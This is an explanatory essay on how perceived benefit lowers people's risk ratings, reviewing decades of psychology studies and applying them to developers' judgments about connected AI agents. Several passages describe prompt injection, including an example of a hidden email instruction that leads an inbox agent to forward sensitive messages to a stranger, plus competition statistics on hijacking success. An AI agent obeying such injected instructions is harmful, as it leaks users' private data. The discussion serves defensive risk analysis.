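# How perceived benefit distorts technologists' risk judgments about AI deployment

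## The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, and why it matters for AI agents

The more useful people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. Psychologists call this the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and established it in studies of pesticides, nuclear power and other twentieth-century hazards. It bears fairly directly on AI because the technologists who build an AI system, configure it or approve its deployment also decide how much protection it gets, and they often have more use for it than anyone else.

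Suppose a software developer connects a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, to the command line of a work laptop, then to a mailbox, then to the open web. Each connection saves time. The agent can now read a customer's emailed bug report, look up the documentation, fix the code, run the tests and send a reply. When a colleague asks how dangerous this setup is on a scale from 1 to 10, the developer answers 2. The answer may be correct, but the developer has made an error if it is low partly because the agent saves time. The time saved is no evidence about whether a stranger could take control of the agent by sending it an email.

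Perceived risk is a person's judgment of how likely and how severe the harm from something is, usually given as a number on a rating scale. Perceived benefit is their judgment of how useful it is. The inverse relation is that when one of these judgments is higher, the other tends to be lower, though either may be inaccurate. The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their overall good or bad feeling about it. On this account, a developer who feels good about an agent that reads email may rate its risk as low without really considering that an attack could come through the mailbox.

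There are more ordinary explanations. The developer may not know how such attacks work, or may have run the agent for months without trouble and stopped thinking about them. A deadline may leave no time for a safer set-up. Or the developer may see the danger and accept it, in which case the permissions would be the same but an honest rating of the risk would be high. The programmer Simon Willison describes himself in roughly that position in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running log of security problems with agents. He says he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, but the risks worry him deeply. One person who sees both high benefit and high risk does not refute the inverse relation, which is a tendency, but his case does show that generous permissions are poor evidence of low perceived risk.

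### From accident statistics to ratings

The research began with an attempt to infer from historical data how people trade risk against benefit. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr compared accidental deaths from technologies in public use with a measure of those technologies' benefits. He held that society had reached acceptable balances between the two through trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show what risks people will tolerate. This method is called revealed preferences.

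Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, restate his main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable level of risk also seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit, so a technology with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got different exponents. Starr had drawn part of his cubic law from miners' wages, which rose with accident rates. Those wages covered ordinary work as well as danger, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for the ordinary work, the remainder rose roughly linearly with risk. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, it was a power of about six, based on three data points. The benefit estimates also depended on the method used. Starr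 had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, and another defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results depended too heavily on the assumptions and that a simple mathematical law of this kind probably did not exist, and they did not present their own numbers as the correct ones.

In Starr's data, risk and benefit rise together because people tolerate more danger from things that are worth more to them. Even if his law had held, it would not have described the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. As Otway and Cohen pointed out, accident records also count only the deaths that occurred, so they don't show how dangerous people thought the activity was at the time. People who accept more deaths from cars than from food colouring because cars are worth more to them are trading safety for benefit. If they instead believed that cars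 were safe because cars are so useful, they would not be making that trade, but the death statistics could look identical.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, skiing, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American online workers and kept close to the original wording, so their account shows how the task worked. Some participants judged each item's benefit to society, counting jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and were told to ignore its risks. The others judged the risk of dying from it and were told to ignore its benefits. Everyone first put the 30 items in order, then gave the lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion,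 so that a 20 meant twice as beneficial or twice as risky.

The 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, although later writers sometimes trace the inverse relation back to it. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no systematic relation either. In their data, differences in benefit account for about half a percent of the variation in risk. Some items do fit the inverse pattern: vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, and smoking scored 13 and 56. But surgery (75 and 45) and nuclear power (58 and 64) scored high on both, and food colouring scored 17 on each.

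The design explains much of this. Different people rated risk and benefit, so neither study could show whether people who thought nuclear power was beneficial also thought it was safe. Averages of 58 for benefit and 64 for risk could easily come from a population split between supporters who would rate it very useful and quite safe and opponents who would rate it the reverse. The inverse relation would be strong within each group but would not appear in the averages.

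Fischhoff and colleagues also asked whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 data, for instance, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and the risk raters wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3. In 1978 this level rose with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. This fits Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, though here the evidence is people's opinions. Fox-Glassman and Weber, however, got correlations of −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. With only 30 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual test of significance, so samples this small cannot settle much about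 a weak relation in either direction.

### Liking as the common source

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, addressed a gap in the earlier design by having the same people judge both the risk and the benefit of a range of activities and technologies. Participants also gave an overall evaluation of each item on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful. The inverse relation appeared clearly on two different measures of association. It was also linked to the overall evaluation, as people tended to rate the benefits high and the risks low for activities they liked, and the reverse for activities they disliked. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confound risk and benefit in their minds, although the two are different properties and call for different evidence.

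The affect heuristic is based on this inverse correlation, but the correlation alone cannot establish it. Liking a technology might lead people to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high. It is just as possible that people judge the risks and benefits first and then like whatever comes out well. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so Melissa Finucane and colleagues later ran experiments that changed what people knew about only the risks or only the benefits.

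The difference matters for decisions, and a simple model shows how. Fox-Glassman and Weber set out a formula from earlier work by Weber and others, in which a person's readiness to take a risk depends on two separate judgments:

risk taking = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* stands for how much the person minds risk. Someone who applies this formula with independent judgments of risk and benefit is making a trade-off, and can rationally accept a large risk for a large benefit. Now suppose that perceived risk falls by *c* for every extra point of perceived benefit. Each extra point then raises the readiness to act by 1 + *bc* instead of 1, because the benefit counts both directly and through the lower perceived risk. If *b* is 1 and *c* is one half, every hour the agent saves counts as an hour and a half. People presumably don't notice this double counting because it still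 feels like weighing risk against benefit.

### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the command line through which a program can control a computer). The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes agents similarly, as systems that use external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. An agent that goes wrong can delete files or send emails, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

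The attack that most worries security researchers is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads cause it to act against its user's wishes. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the attack works because the user's request and the web page or email the agent fetches end up in a single sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions came from whom. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent that manages the inbox reads it, collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the stranger, without the user having to click on anything.

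Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older database attack that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted text. He complains that many developers now think it means talking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking. Developers who make that mistake often conclude that the problem is the model vendor's responsibility and ignore it. They would also perceive the risk as low, and their misunderstanding would explain this even if they had no warm feelings about the agent.

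Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft in the email example needs all three. It fails if the agent cannot see anything confidential, processes mail only from trusted senders, or can write only to approved addresses. An ordinary mailbox has all three elements, since it holds private correspondence, accepts text from anybody and sends messages. The developer in the opening example has added a shell, which may reach stored passwords, and a browser, which can also bring in untrusted content and send data out.

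These same connections make the agent useful. The Frontier Model Forum observes that every tool an agent can use expands both its capability and its exposure. Restricting an agent's scope can also make it less usable. So for agents, actual risk and actual benefit tend to rise together as permissions grow, much as Starr supposed for technology in general. If perceived risk falls as perceived benefit rises, the gap between perceived and actual risk will be widest for the most heavily connected agents, whose owners are the most pleased with them.

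That argument assumes that safeguards stay the same, but they have changed in 2026. In June OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests to make it harder for injected instructions to send data out. It does not stop the injections themselves, and the company's security chief said it was not meant for everyone, since it reduces functionality. In August Anthropic published a test of auto mode, a setting in which its coding agent Claude Code checks its own proposed actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's current models. Willison would love to believe that this solves the problem, but he asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack inside a malicious software package.

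His standard is strict because an attacker can keep trying. A defence that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. No successful attacks in 720 attempts is a much better result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4 percent on attacks of the kind tested, and somewhat more if repeated runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

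The developer's 2 therefore also has to be judged against the agent's residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards are in place. A 2 might be a fair estimate for a well-defended agent but far too low for one that the developer built from unvetted tools.

The early studies could not establish whether the inverse relation contributed to that rating of 2. They left open whether the relation is an error at all, since useful things may really be safer in some settings, and whether it occurs in technologists. Starr surveyed no one, Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed members of a civic organisation, and Alhakami and Slovic asked people to rate general hazards that they had not built and did not have to defend. No known study has traced how AI developers' feelings about an agent affect their risk ratings and then the permissions they grant it. Restricting those permissions would reduce the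 risk. Training might improve developers' judgment, or an employer might instead forbid any agent to combine private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel.

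## When judging useful things safe is a mistake and when it is not

People rate more beneficial things as less risky, and psychologists usually treat this inverse relation as an error of judgment. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) gives the reasoning. Risk and benefit are distinct. For example, people go roller-blading for fun and risk a collision with a car. In the world, the two tend to rise together. Very beneficial activities may be dangerous or safe, but activities with little benefit are rarely very dangerous, because if they were, "they would be proscribed". Since risk and benefit aren't negatively correlated in the world, the negative correlation in people's ratings must come from the way they judge.

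The argument works if its premises are true and if people mean by "risk" what the researchers mean by it. Neither is obvious.

### Risk and benefit in the world

Finucane and colleagues offer no measurements for the positive correlation between risk and benefit, only a graph labeled "hypothesized". Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015) state the correlation as a fact in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*. Starr's accident statistics come closest to supporting it, but his results depended heavily on his assumptions.

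The idea behind it is that society filters technologies. As a toy example, suppose inventors produce technologies whose risk and benefit are unrelated, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and society bans every technology with more risk than benefit. Risk and benefit then have a correlation of +0.5 among the technologies that remain.

But researchers who write questionnaires about hazards also filter, since they don't ask people to rate the risks of things like paper clips. If society bans nothing, and the researcher leaves out every item whose risk and benefit add up to less than 1, risk and benefit have a correlation of −0.5 among the remaining items. This kind of selection effect is called Berkson's paradox, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a possible flaw in its own survey of 71 imagined AI futures.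 If society's bans and the researcher's selection both apply, the correlation in this toy world is exactly zero. So the true correlation among the items on a questionnaire could have either sign, and a rater who judged every item perfectly might still show an inverse relation.

Bans are also slow and incomplete. Cigarettes are legal, although the students in Finucane and colleagues' study rated them near the bottom for benefit and near the top for risk. Somebody also has to notice a danger before a ban can follow, so the premise is weakest for new technology. Pesticides have been through decades of accidents, lawsuits and regulation, whereas AI agents have been in use for very little time.

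For agents, the better argument for a positive correlation between usefulness and risk is that giving an agent the access it needs to be useful also exposes it to attack. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, whose data are perfectly confidential but useless to everyone. An agent's usefulness also depends on the capability of its underlying model, which was only weakly correlated with resistance to attack in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer models have since replaced both). Gemini 2.5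 Pro was highly capable as well as highly vulnerable.

A team that has already decided what access to grant and is choosing between models can therefore infer little about a model's security from its capability. Usefulness is a poor reason to expect safety, whether the usefulness comes from wider access or from a more capable model. However, attack success rates do not measure expected losses, and the relation could differ for whole deployments with their safeguards.

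### Sensible reasons for a low rating

People asked to rate a thing's risk may also be rating whether it leaves them better or worse off overall. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings by 175 people of products, technologies and activities ranging from hair dyes to nuclear power plants. They used regression on the average ratings for 84 items to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to perceived risk, controlling for the others. On a standardised scale, perceived risk rose with the threat to future generations (0.77) and with the number of deaths people expected in an average year (0.37). It fell with personal pleasure (−0.19) and, less clearly, with economic benefit (−0.14). Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that people seemed to be giving "net" ratings, with benefits already subtracted from risks.

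On that reading, the developer who rates an agent's risk as 2 means that the agent is well worth having, and need not be wrong about attacks. Subtracting benefit from risk in this way can also produce a substantial correlation between the two ratings. If risk and benefit are unrelated and vary equally, someone who subtracts half the benefit from every risk before answering will show a correlation of about −0.45.

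Finucane and colleagues accept that the earlier correlational work could not exclude this explanation. But the regression can't confirm it, because people who judged risk by how much they liked something would produce the same negative coefficients. The link with deaths shows only that respondents' ratings were consistent with their own estimates of deaths, which might have been wrong.

A net rating is harmless until someone uses it as a risk estimate. A manager who weighs the developer's rating of 2 against the time the agent saves counts the benefit twice. Gregory and Mendelsohn warn against using such ratings in analyses that treat risks and benefits separately. It would be better to ask for a specific estimate, such as the chance that a hidden instruction will succeed this year or the expected loss in dollars. Sokolowska and Sleboda found that feelings about a hazard guided general judgments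 of its risks and benefits but not specific ones.

Risk can also reduce the actual benefit, which weakens the premise that the two are distinct. If a mail agent forwards the customer list to a stranger, the company will probably switch it off, and it will no longer save anyone time. Someone who expects this is right to lower their estimate of the agent's usefulness. But this reasoning doesn't justify lowering an estimate of the risk on hearing that the agent saves ten hours a week instead of five.

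Spending on safety does supply such a reason. Organisations protect what they value, so a valuable system may have a low residual risk because its owner has paid for good safeguards. Gordon and Loeb's model shows how far this goes. A firm holds information with a potential loss *L*, which is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. Without further protection an attempt succeeds with probability *v*. Spending *z* on security lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The firm chooses *z* to maximise the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

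[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The best *z* rises with *L*, so the firm should spend more on guarding more valuable information. To see what happens to the risk, take one of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb analyse, *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β, in which α and β describe how productive the spending is. Let β be 1, α be 0.00001 and *v* be one half, and suppose that an attack is certain. These numbers are invented, but they give round results:

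| Potential loss | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $100,000 | 25% | $200,000 |
| $3,200,000 | $300,000 | 12.5% | $400,000 |

Attackers are half as likely to get into the more valuable system, but the owner's expected loss is twice as large. Under Gordon and Loeb's other formula, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), the remaining expected loss is the same however much is at stake, as long as some spending is worthwhile. So a person who thinks valuable systems are harder to break into may well be right, but neither formula supports the conclusion that those systems carry a smaller expected loss. When someone rates risk on a scale from 1 to 10, we can't tell whether they are judging the likelihood of a break-in or the expected loss.

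The explanation also depends on safeguards being worth buying. In the second formula, a firm should spend nothing on protecting extremely vulnerable information, because the money would barely help. With $400,000 at stake and α again at 0.00001, this applies when the chance of a successful attack exceeds roughly 70 percent. A valuable agent with no effective defence against prompt injection may therefore be no better protected than a less valuable one, and a developer would have little reason to assume it has better safeguards.

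Trust may also explain why people judge useful things safe. Most people who use an agent can't inspect its model and have to rely on the company that made it. If they believe the company is competent, they can reasonably expect its product to be both useful and secure. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* describes a survey of University of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened once the analysis controlled for trust in the people and institutions behind the technology.

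In that study's model, however, social trust comes from shared values, and a vendor can share a developer's values and still ship an insecure product. The statistical result is also ambiguous. If people trust a company because they like its technology, controlling for trust removes part of the effect of liking. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a review of this literature, points out that most of the studies are surveys, which provide limited information about causation.

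### Three ways to compute the correlation

Whether any of these explanations fits a study depends partly on how the researchers computed the correlation. Imagine that 100 developers each rate 20 agent tools for risk and benefit. The researchers could average the ratings for each tool and correlate the 20 pairs of averages. They could also correlate one developer's 20 pairs of ratings, or the 100 developers' pairs of ratings for one tool.

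Correlations of averages are often the strongest, because averaging removes much of the random variation between people. But they can also hide an inverse relation completely, as in the imagined split between supporters and opponents of nuclear power. If the more useful tools on the list happen to be the safer ones, both the averages and the ratings of a single developer will show an inverse relation even when every developer is accurate.

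Correlating different people's ratings of a single tool avoids this problem, since everyone is rating the same tool, but they may be using it in different circumstances. One developer may run it in a well-built sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, and give it plenty of work, while another has no sandbox and barely dares to use it. Their ratings of risk and benefit would be inversely related, and both developers could be right. People who give high numbers to everything also push the correlation upwards, which can mask a real inverse relation.

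The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depends heavily on how it is calculated. Among the students in Finucane and colleagues' experiment who rated hazards without time pressure, it was −0.62 when each hazard's ratings were averaged across students, −0.33 across hazards for the typical student, and −0.12 across students for the typical hazard.

The same survey can suggest that expertise weakens the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit or that it makes no difference, depending on how the ratings are averaged. When Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the AI scenarios that person had seen and then compared people, the correlation was −0.30 among academic AI experts and −0.64 among the German public, so the experts appeared much less prone to the inverse relation. When they averaged over people and compared the 71 scenarios, the correlation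 was −0.53 for the experts and −0.52 for the public.

### A wrong rating and a right choice

A hypothetical example shows how judging risk from liking can go wrong, and when it may not. A company can adopt one of three agent tools. The first reads public documentation, the second can also edit the company's code, and the third can do all of this as well as use the company mailbox and browse the web. Wider access makes a tool more valuable, but it also raises the loss the company should expect from it each year with its present safeguards.

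| Tool | Yearly value | Expected yearly loss | Value minus loss | Risk rating based on liking (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 8 |
| Code | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 5 |
| Mail and web | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | 2 |

A developer who likes the tools in proportion to their value, and judges the ones they like more to be safer, will rank the risks exactly backwards. The developer will also choose the mail and web tool, which is the right choice if the company bears the losses itself and can afford a bad year. That tool remains the best of the three until its expected loss passes $90,000.

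The mistake costs money later. Suppose a filter on outgoing messages would cost $10,000 a year and halve the $50,000 expected loss from the mail and web tool. It would save $25,000, so the company should buy it. A developer who believes the expected loss is only $1,000 will think the filter saves $500 and turn it down. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to Gordon and Loeb's model, gives the rule of thumb that a firm should generally spend no more than about 37 percent of an expected loss on preventing it, though researchers have found exceptions. That ceiling is about $18,400 for a $50,000 loss but under $400 for a $1,000 loss. The developer might also fail to notice if a new kind of attack pushed the expected loss above $90,000, since the tool would be as pleasant to use as before.

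A second developer might correctly estimate the loss at $50,000 and choose the same tool. This developer has accepted the risk rather than misjudged it, and will buy the filter. Accepting a risk can still be objectionable. If $40,000 of the expected loss falls on customers whose private messages leak, a company that counts only its own $10,000 will spend too little on protection even though it judged the danger correctly. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that Gordon and Loeb's original model left out losses to outsiders, and that later work had to add them.

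Someone who knew all the figures and gave net ratings would put the tools in the same order as the first developer, because the mail and web tool leaves the company best off. The 8, 5 and 2 in the table therefore don't prove that the first developer is confused. We can't tell these two people apart from the correlation between their risk and benefit ratings, however strong it is.

Researchers could test whether perceived benefit distorts perceived risk by describing the mail and web tool to two groups of developers, with the same access, data and safeguards, but telling one group that it saves $120,000 a year and the other that it saves $20,000. Both groups would then estimate the chance of a successful attack. The description would have to fix everything that might link the savings to that chance, including how much the owner spends on security and how attractive a target the tool is. If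 the group told of the larger savings still gave lower estimates, perceived benefit would be distorting their judgment of the risk.

Researchers could also ask developers to guess how often the competition's attackers succeeded against a particular model, then compare the guesses with the measured rates. A developer who guessed 0.5 percent for a model with a rate of 8.5 percent would be wrong by a factor of 17, whatever they meant by risk in general. Either ignorance or liking the model could explain that error. To attribute it to perceived benefit, the researchers would have to find that developers who considered a model more useful underestimated its rate by more than equally well-informed colleagues who considered it less useful.

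## Experiments that change only the benefit information

People who read only about a technology's benefits, and nothing about its dangers, tend to rate it as slightly less risky afterwards. Finucane and colleagues found this in 2000 with students at the University of Oregon, and a 2022 replication with about seven times as many people had the same result. Because these experiments randomly assign what people read, they can show that the benefit information causes the change in risk ratings, which correlations can't. But the participants were students and paid online volunteers, and they rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. No known experiment of this kind has sampled people who build AI agents or approve their deployment.

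### What the Oregon students read

About 213 students (the paper also gives 219) rated how beneficial and how risky each of the three technologies was to American society, on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each one and rated everything again. Each student got only one of four kinds of text: high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk. The instructions for the benefit texts said that the technologies also had risks, but that these would not be discussed.

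In the high-benefit text, students read that nuclear power needed no oil imports or dwindling fossil fuels and could supply almost unlimited electricity. In the low-benefit text, they read that it supplied only a small percentage of the nation's electricity and that geothermal, solar and wind power could eventually replace it. Neither text contained anything about accidents, radiation or waste.

Someone who judges risk and benefit separately has no reason to change their risk rating after reading either the high-benefit or the low-benefit text. But if people rely on the affect heuristic, a favourable text improves their overall feeling about nuclear power, so the high-benefit text should lower perceived risk and the low-benefit text should raise it. Likewise, a high-risk text should lower perceived benefit and a low-risk text should raise it.

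In ten of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average rating for whichever attribute the text left out, risk or benefit, moved in the predicted direction. For example, after students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. The two exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

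Individual students were much less predictable. Each read three texts, for a total of 657 readings. The rating that a text was meant to change directly moved as intended in only half of the readings, stayed the same in a third, and moved the wrong way in 16 percent. When it moved as intended, the student's other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of the readings.

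Looking only at the readings where the text worked also gives up part of the advantage of an experiment, because chance decided which text each student read but not whether it persuaded them. A student who happened to feel warmer towards nuclear power the second time would count as persuaded by the high-benefit text, and would probably lower the risk rating too. It is safer to count all 657 readings. In those, the rating that the text left out moved as predicted 34 percent of the time and the opposite way 22 percent of the time, which is a real tendency but not a strong one.

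The texts also contained information that could bear on risk. Students in the high-benefit group read that nuclear power already produced a large share of the country's electricity. A reader might reasonably think that serious dangers in an industry of that size would have become apparent by now, and so rate the risk lower. This would be an inference from experience, not liking distorting judgment. An equivalent text about an AI agent would have to avoid mentioning how many companies use it.

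### A larger replication and an asymmetry

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the original texts and registered their analysis plan in advance. After exclusions, they had 1,552 participants from two online panels, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Unlike the original analysis, their statistical model accounted for the dependence between three readings by the same person.

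| Text | Rating the text left out | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four changes are in the direction that the affect heuristic predicts. The exception is again the low-benefit text, which lowered the perceived benefit of the technology but did not produce the predicted rise in perceived risk.

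If the same holds for AI agents, promotion could do damage that is hard to undo. A developer might hear that an agent will save ten hours a week, become a little less worried about it, and later learn that it saves only two. The worry might not return, even though the hours saved were never a reason to worry less. However, the participants who read that a technology was not very useful had not first read that it was very useful, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a promised benefit turns out to be smaller.

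Efendić and colleagues suggest several reasons for the asymmetry. A paragraph about how natural gas can't run a refrigerator may be too dull to change anyone's feelings, whereas information about risks provokes feelings more easily. People may also pay more attention to risks in general. Or they may have noticed that things with little benefit are rarely very dangerous, so learning that something isn't much use could make it seem safer and cancel the effect of liking it less.

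People's risk ratings may also have drifted down between the two rounds regardless of what they read. The experiment had no group that read a neutral text, so we can't tell. If the drift was 0.38 points, then the high-benefit text lowered perceived risk by 0.24 and the low-benefit text raised it by 0.24, so the two effects were equal in size. The difference of 0.48 points between the two groups would be the same with or without drift. The evidence that benefit information affects perceived risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so in only one direction.

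According to the replication's regression estimates, perceived benefit was about 2.3 points higher after the high-benefit texts than after the low-benefit texts, and perceived risk was 0.48 points lower. Each extra point of perceived benefit therefore reduced perceived risk by roughly 0.2 points, assuming that the texts affected perceived risk only by changing perceived benefit. That makes *c* about 0.2 in the earlier formula for risk taking. If *b* is 1, every hour the agent saves then counts as 1.2 hours, rather than the 1.5 hours in the invented example.

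Information about risk affected perceived benefit about three times as strongly as information about benefit affected perceived risk. The high-risk and low-risk texts moved perceived risk about 2.8 points apart and perceived benefit 1.75 points apart, or about 0.6 points of benefit for each point of risk. A warning about prompt injection may therefore make a coding agent seem less useful, even though the warning has no bearing on how fast the agent writes code.

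An effect of this size could lower a developer's rating from 3 to somewhere between 2 and 3, but not from 7 to 2. However, the participants read only one paragraph about each technology and rated it again immediately afterwards. Someone who uses an agent every day and enjoys it gets much more favorable information, which might add to the effect or might stop making any difference after the first week.

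### New products and security hazards

Most people already have opinions about nuclear power, and those opinions may be hard to shift. An AI agent is more like the new consumer products that King and Slovic (2014) used in the three experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Early Judgments of Product Innovations*. Participants had never seen the products and rated the risks and benefits from their own point of view instead of society's.

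One of the experiments closely followed the Oregon design, with 150 people and three products: the Power Mat, Vaccine Strips and Simple GPS. The link between risk and benefit ratings was stronger than it had been for nuclear power and the other technologies in the Oregon study. When a text changed the rating it targeted, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 62 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 17 percent of the time.

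The texts promoting a product were the least successful of the four kinds. They raised perceived benefit in only 43 percent of cases, while the texts about dangers raised perceived risk in 75 percent. In two combinations of text and product, a benefit text had no detectable effect on perceived benefit, yet perceived risk moved significantly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. King and Slovic count these as support for the affect heuristic because perceived benefit had also moved slightly in the wrong direction. That seems generous, since a change in perceived benefit too small to detect is unlikely to explain the change in risk ratings.

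In another experiment, King and Slovic tried to change how much people liked three products without telling them anything about risks or benefits. They told some of the 42 participants that most people in an earlier study had liked the products, told others that most had disliked them, and told a third group nothing. Participants who heard that most people had disliked the products liked them less, averaging 6.74 on an 11-point scale compared with 8.06 in the group that heard nothing. They also rated the risks higher and the benefits lower. Perceived benefit exceeded perceived risk by about four points in the group that heard nothing, but the two were nearly equal in the group told that most people had disliked the products.

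This is the most direct attempt in these studies to change how much people like a product and measure the effect on perceived risk. Its weakness is that other people's dislike is evidence about the product. If most people who looked at a new tricycle disliked it, perhaps they noticed that it tips over. Only hearing that others disliked the products made a detectable difference, presumably because participants already liked them. In the 2022 replication, by contrast, good news about benefits affected perceived risk more than bad news did. People's starting opinions may matter a lot. An advertisement may do little to raise the enthusiasm of a developer who already loves an agent, while a colleague's complaint could lower it considerably.

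The work closest to agent security is *Risk as affect* (van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues, 2020), which reports two studies of the affect heuristic in cybersecurity, with 63 and 233 people. Van Schaik and colleagues measured people's feelings as well as perceived risk and perceived benefit, and concluded that feelings influence how risky people think cybersecurity hazards are. They were interested in how ordinary internet users behave. A person deciding whether to reuse a password is in some ways like a developer deciding whether to let an agent read email, since both give up some security for convenience. But the developer knows more about computers and often decides for other people too.

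CREST's *Risk, benefits and the affect heuristic in security behaviours*, a commentary from a British research centre, applies the affect heuristic to security behaviour. It suggests that people who are thinking about what they gain from poor security habits may be less responsive to warnings, because the gains make the risk seem smaller. This is plausible for agents, whose owners see the gains every day, but the commentary does not test it.

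### Feeling, remembering or inferring

The text experiments give fairly good evidence that information about benefits changes perceived risk, but much weaker evidence that feelings are responsible. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor the team that repeated their experiment measured how people felt about the technologies before and after reading. Van Schaik and colleagues call the failure to measure affect a major shortcoming of the earlier research. That is slightly unfair to Alhakami and Slovic, who did ask for people's overall evaluations, but it is right about the experiments that provide most of the evidence.

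Finucane and colleagues had approached the question differently, by giving people less time to think. Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had no time limit. The others had 5.2 seconds per item, with a clock that ran down from green to red and a computer that beeped until they clicked. If people use their feelings as a shortcut, they should do so more when hurried, which should strengthen the inverse relation between their risk and benefit ratings.

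Time pressure slightly strengthened the negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings. The average correlation within each student's ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, excluding cigarettes and solar power because they were so extreme. The difference is borderline significant on a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a probability of about 0.11, which most researchers would not call significant.

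The results look stronger when we compare students with each other on one item at a time. The average correlation was then −0.37 under pressure and −0.12 without it, and 19 of the 23 items moved in the predicted direction. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from 0.07 without pressure to −0.71 with it. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the correlation for any single item is unreliable, but it would be surprising for so many items to shift the same way by chance, even given that the same students rated all of them.

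The time pressure was also mild. Hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per item and the others took about 5.5, so even the unhurried group hardly deliberated.

King and Slovic ran a similar test with their new products and got a different result. They had some participants hold a nine-digit number in memory while rating, which should also make careful thought harder. The average correlation was −0.43 for these participants and −0.42 for those with nothing to remember. Asking people to list and rank each product's risks and benefits before rating it did weaken the correlation, to −0.22. King and Slovic conclude that people judge new products intuitively by default, so taking away some of their attention changes little.

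Together, the two experiments suggest that more careful thought weakens the inverse relation, but they don't show that feelings cause it. A person in a hurry might equally rely on a quick inference, such as "everybody uses this, so it must be fine". Efendić and colleagues raise an even simpler possibility, that people take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The two scales would then partly measure the same judgment, and someone who answers quickly would give matching answers.

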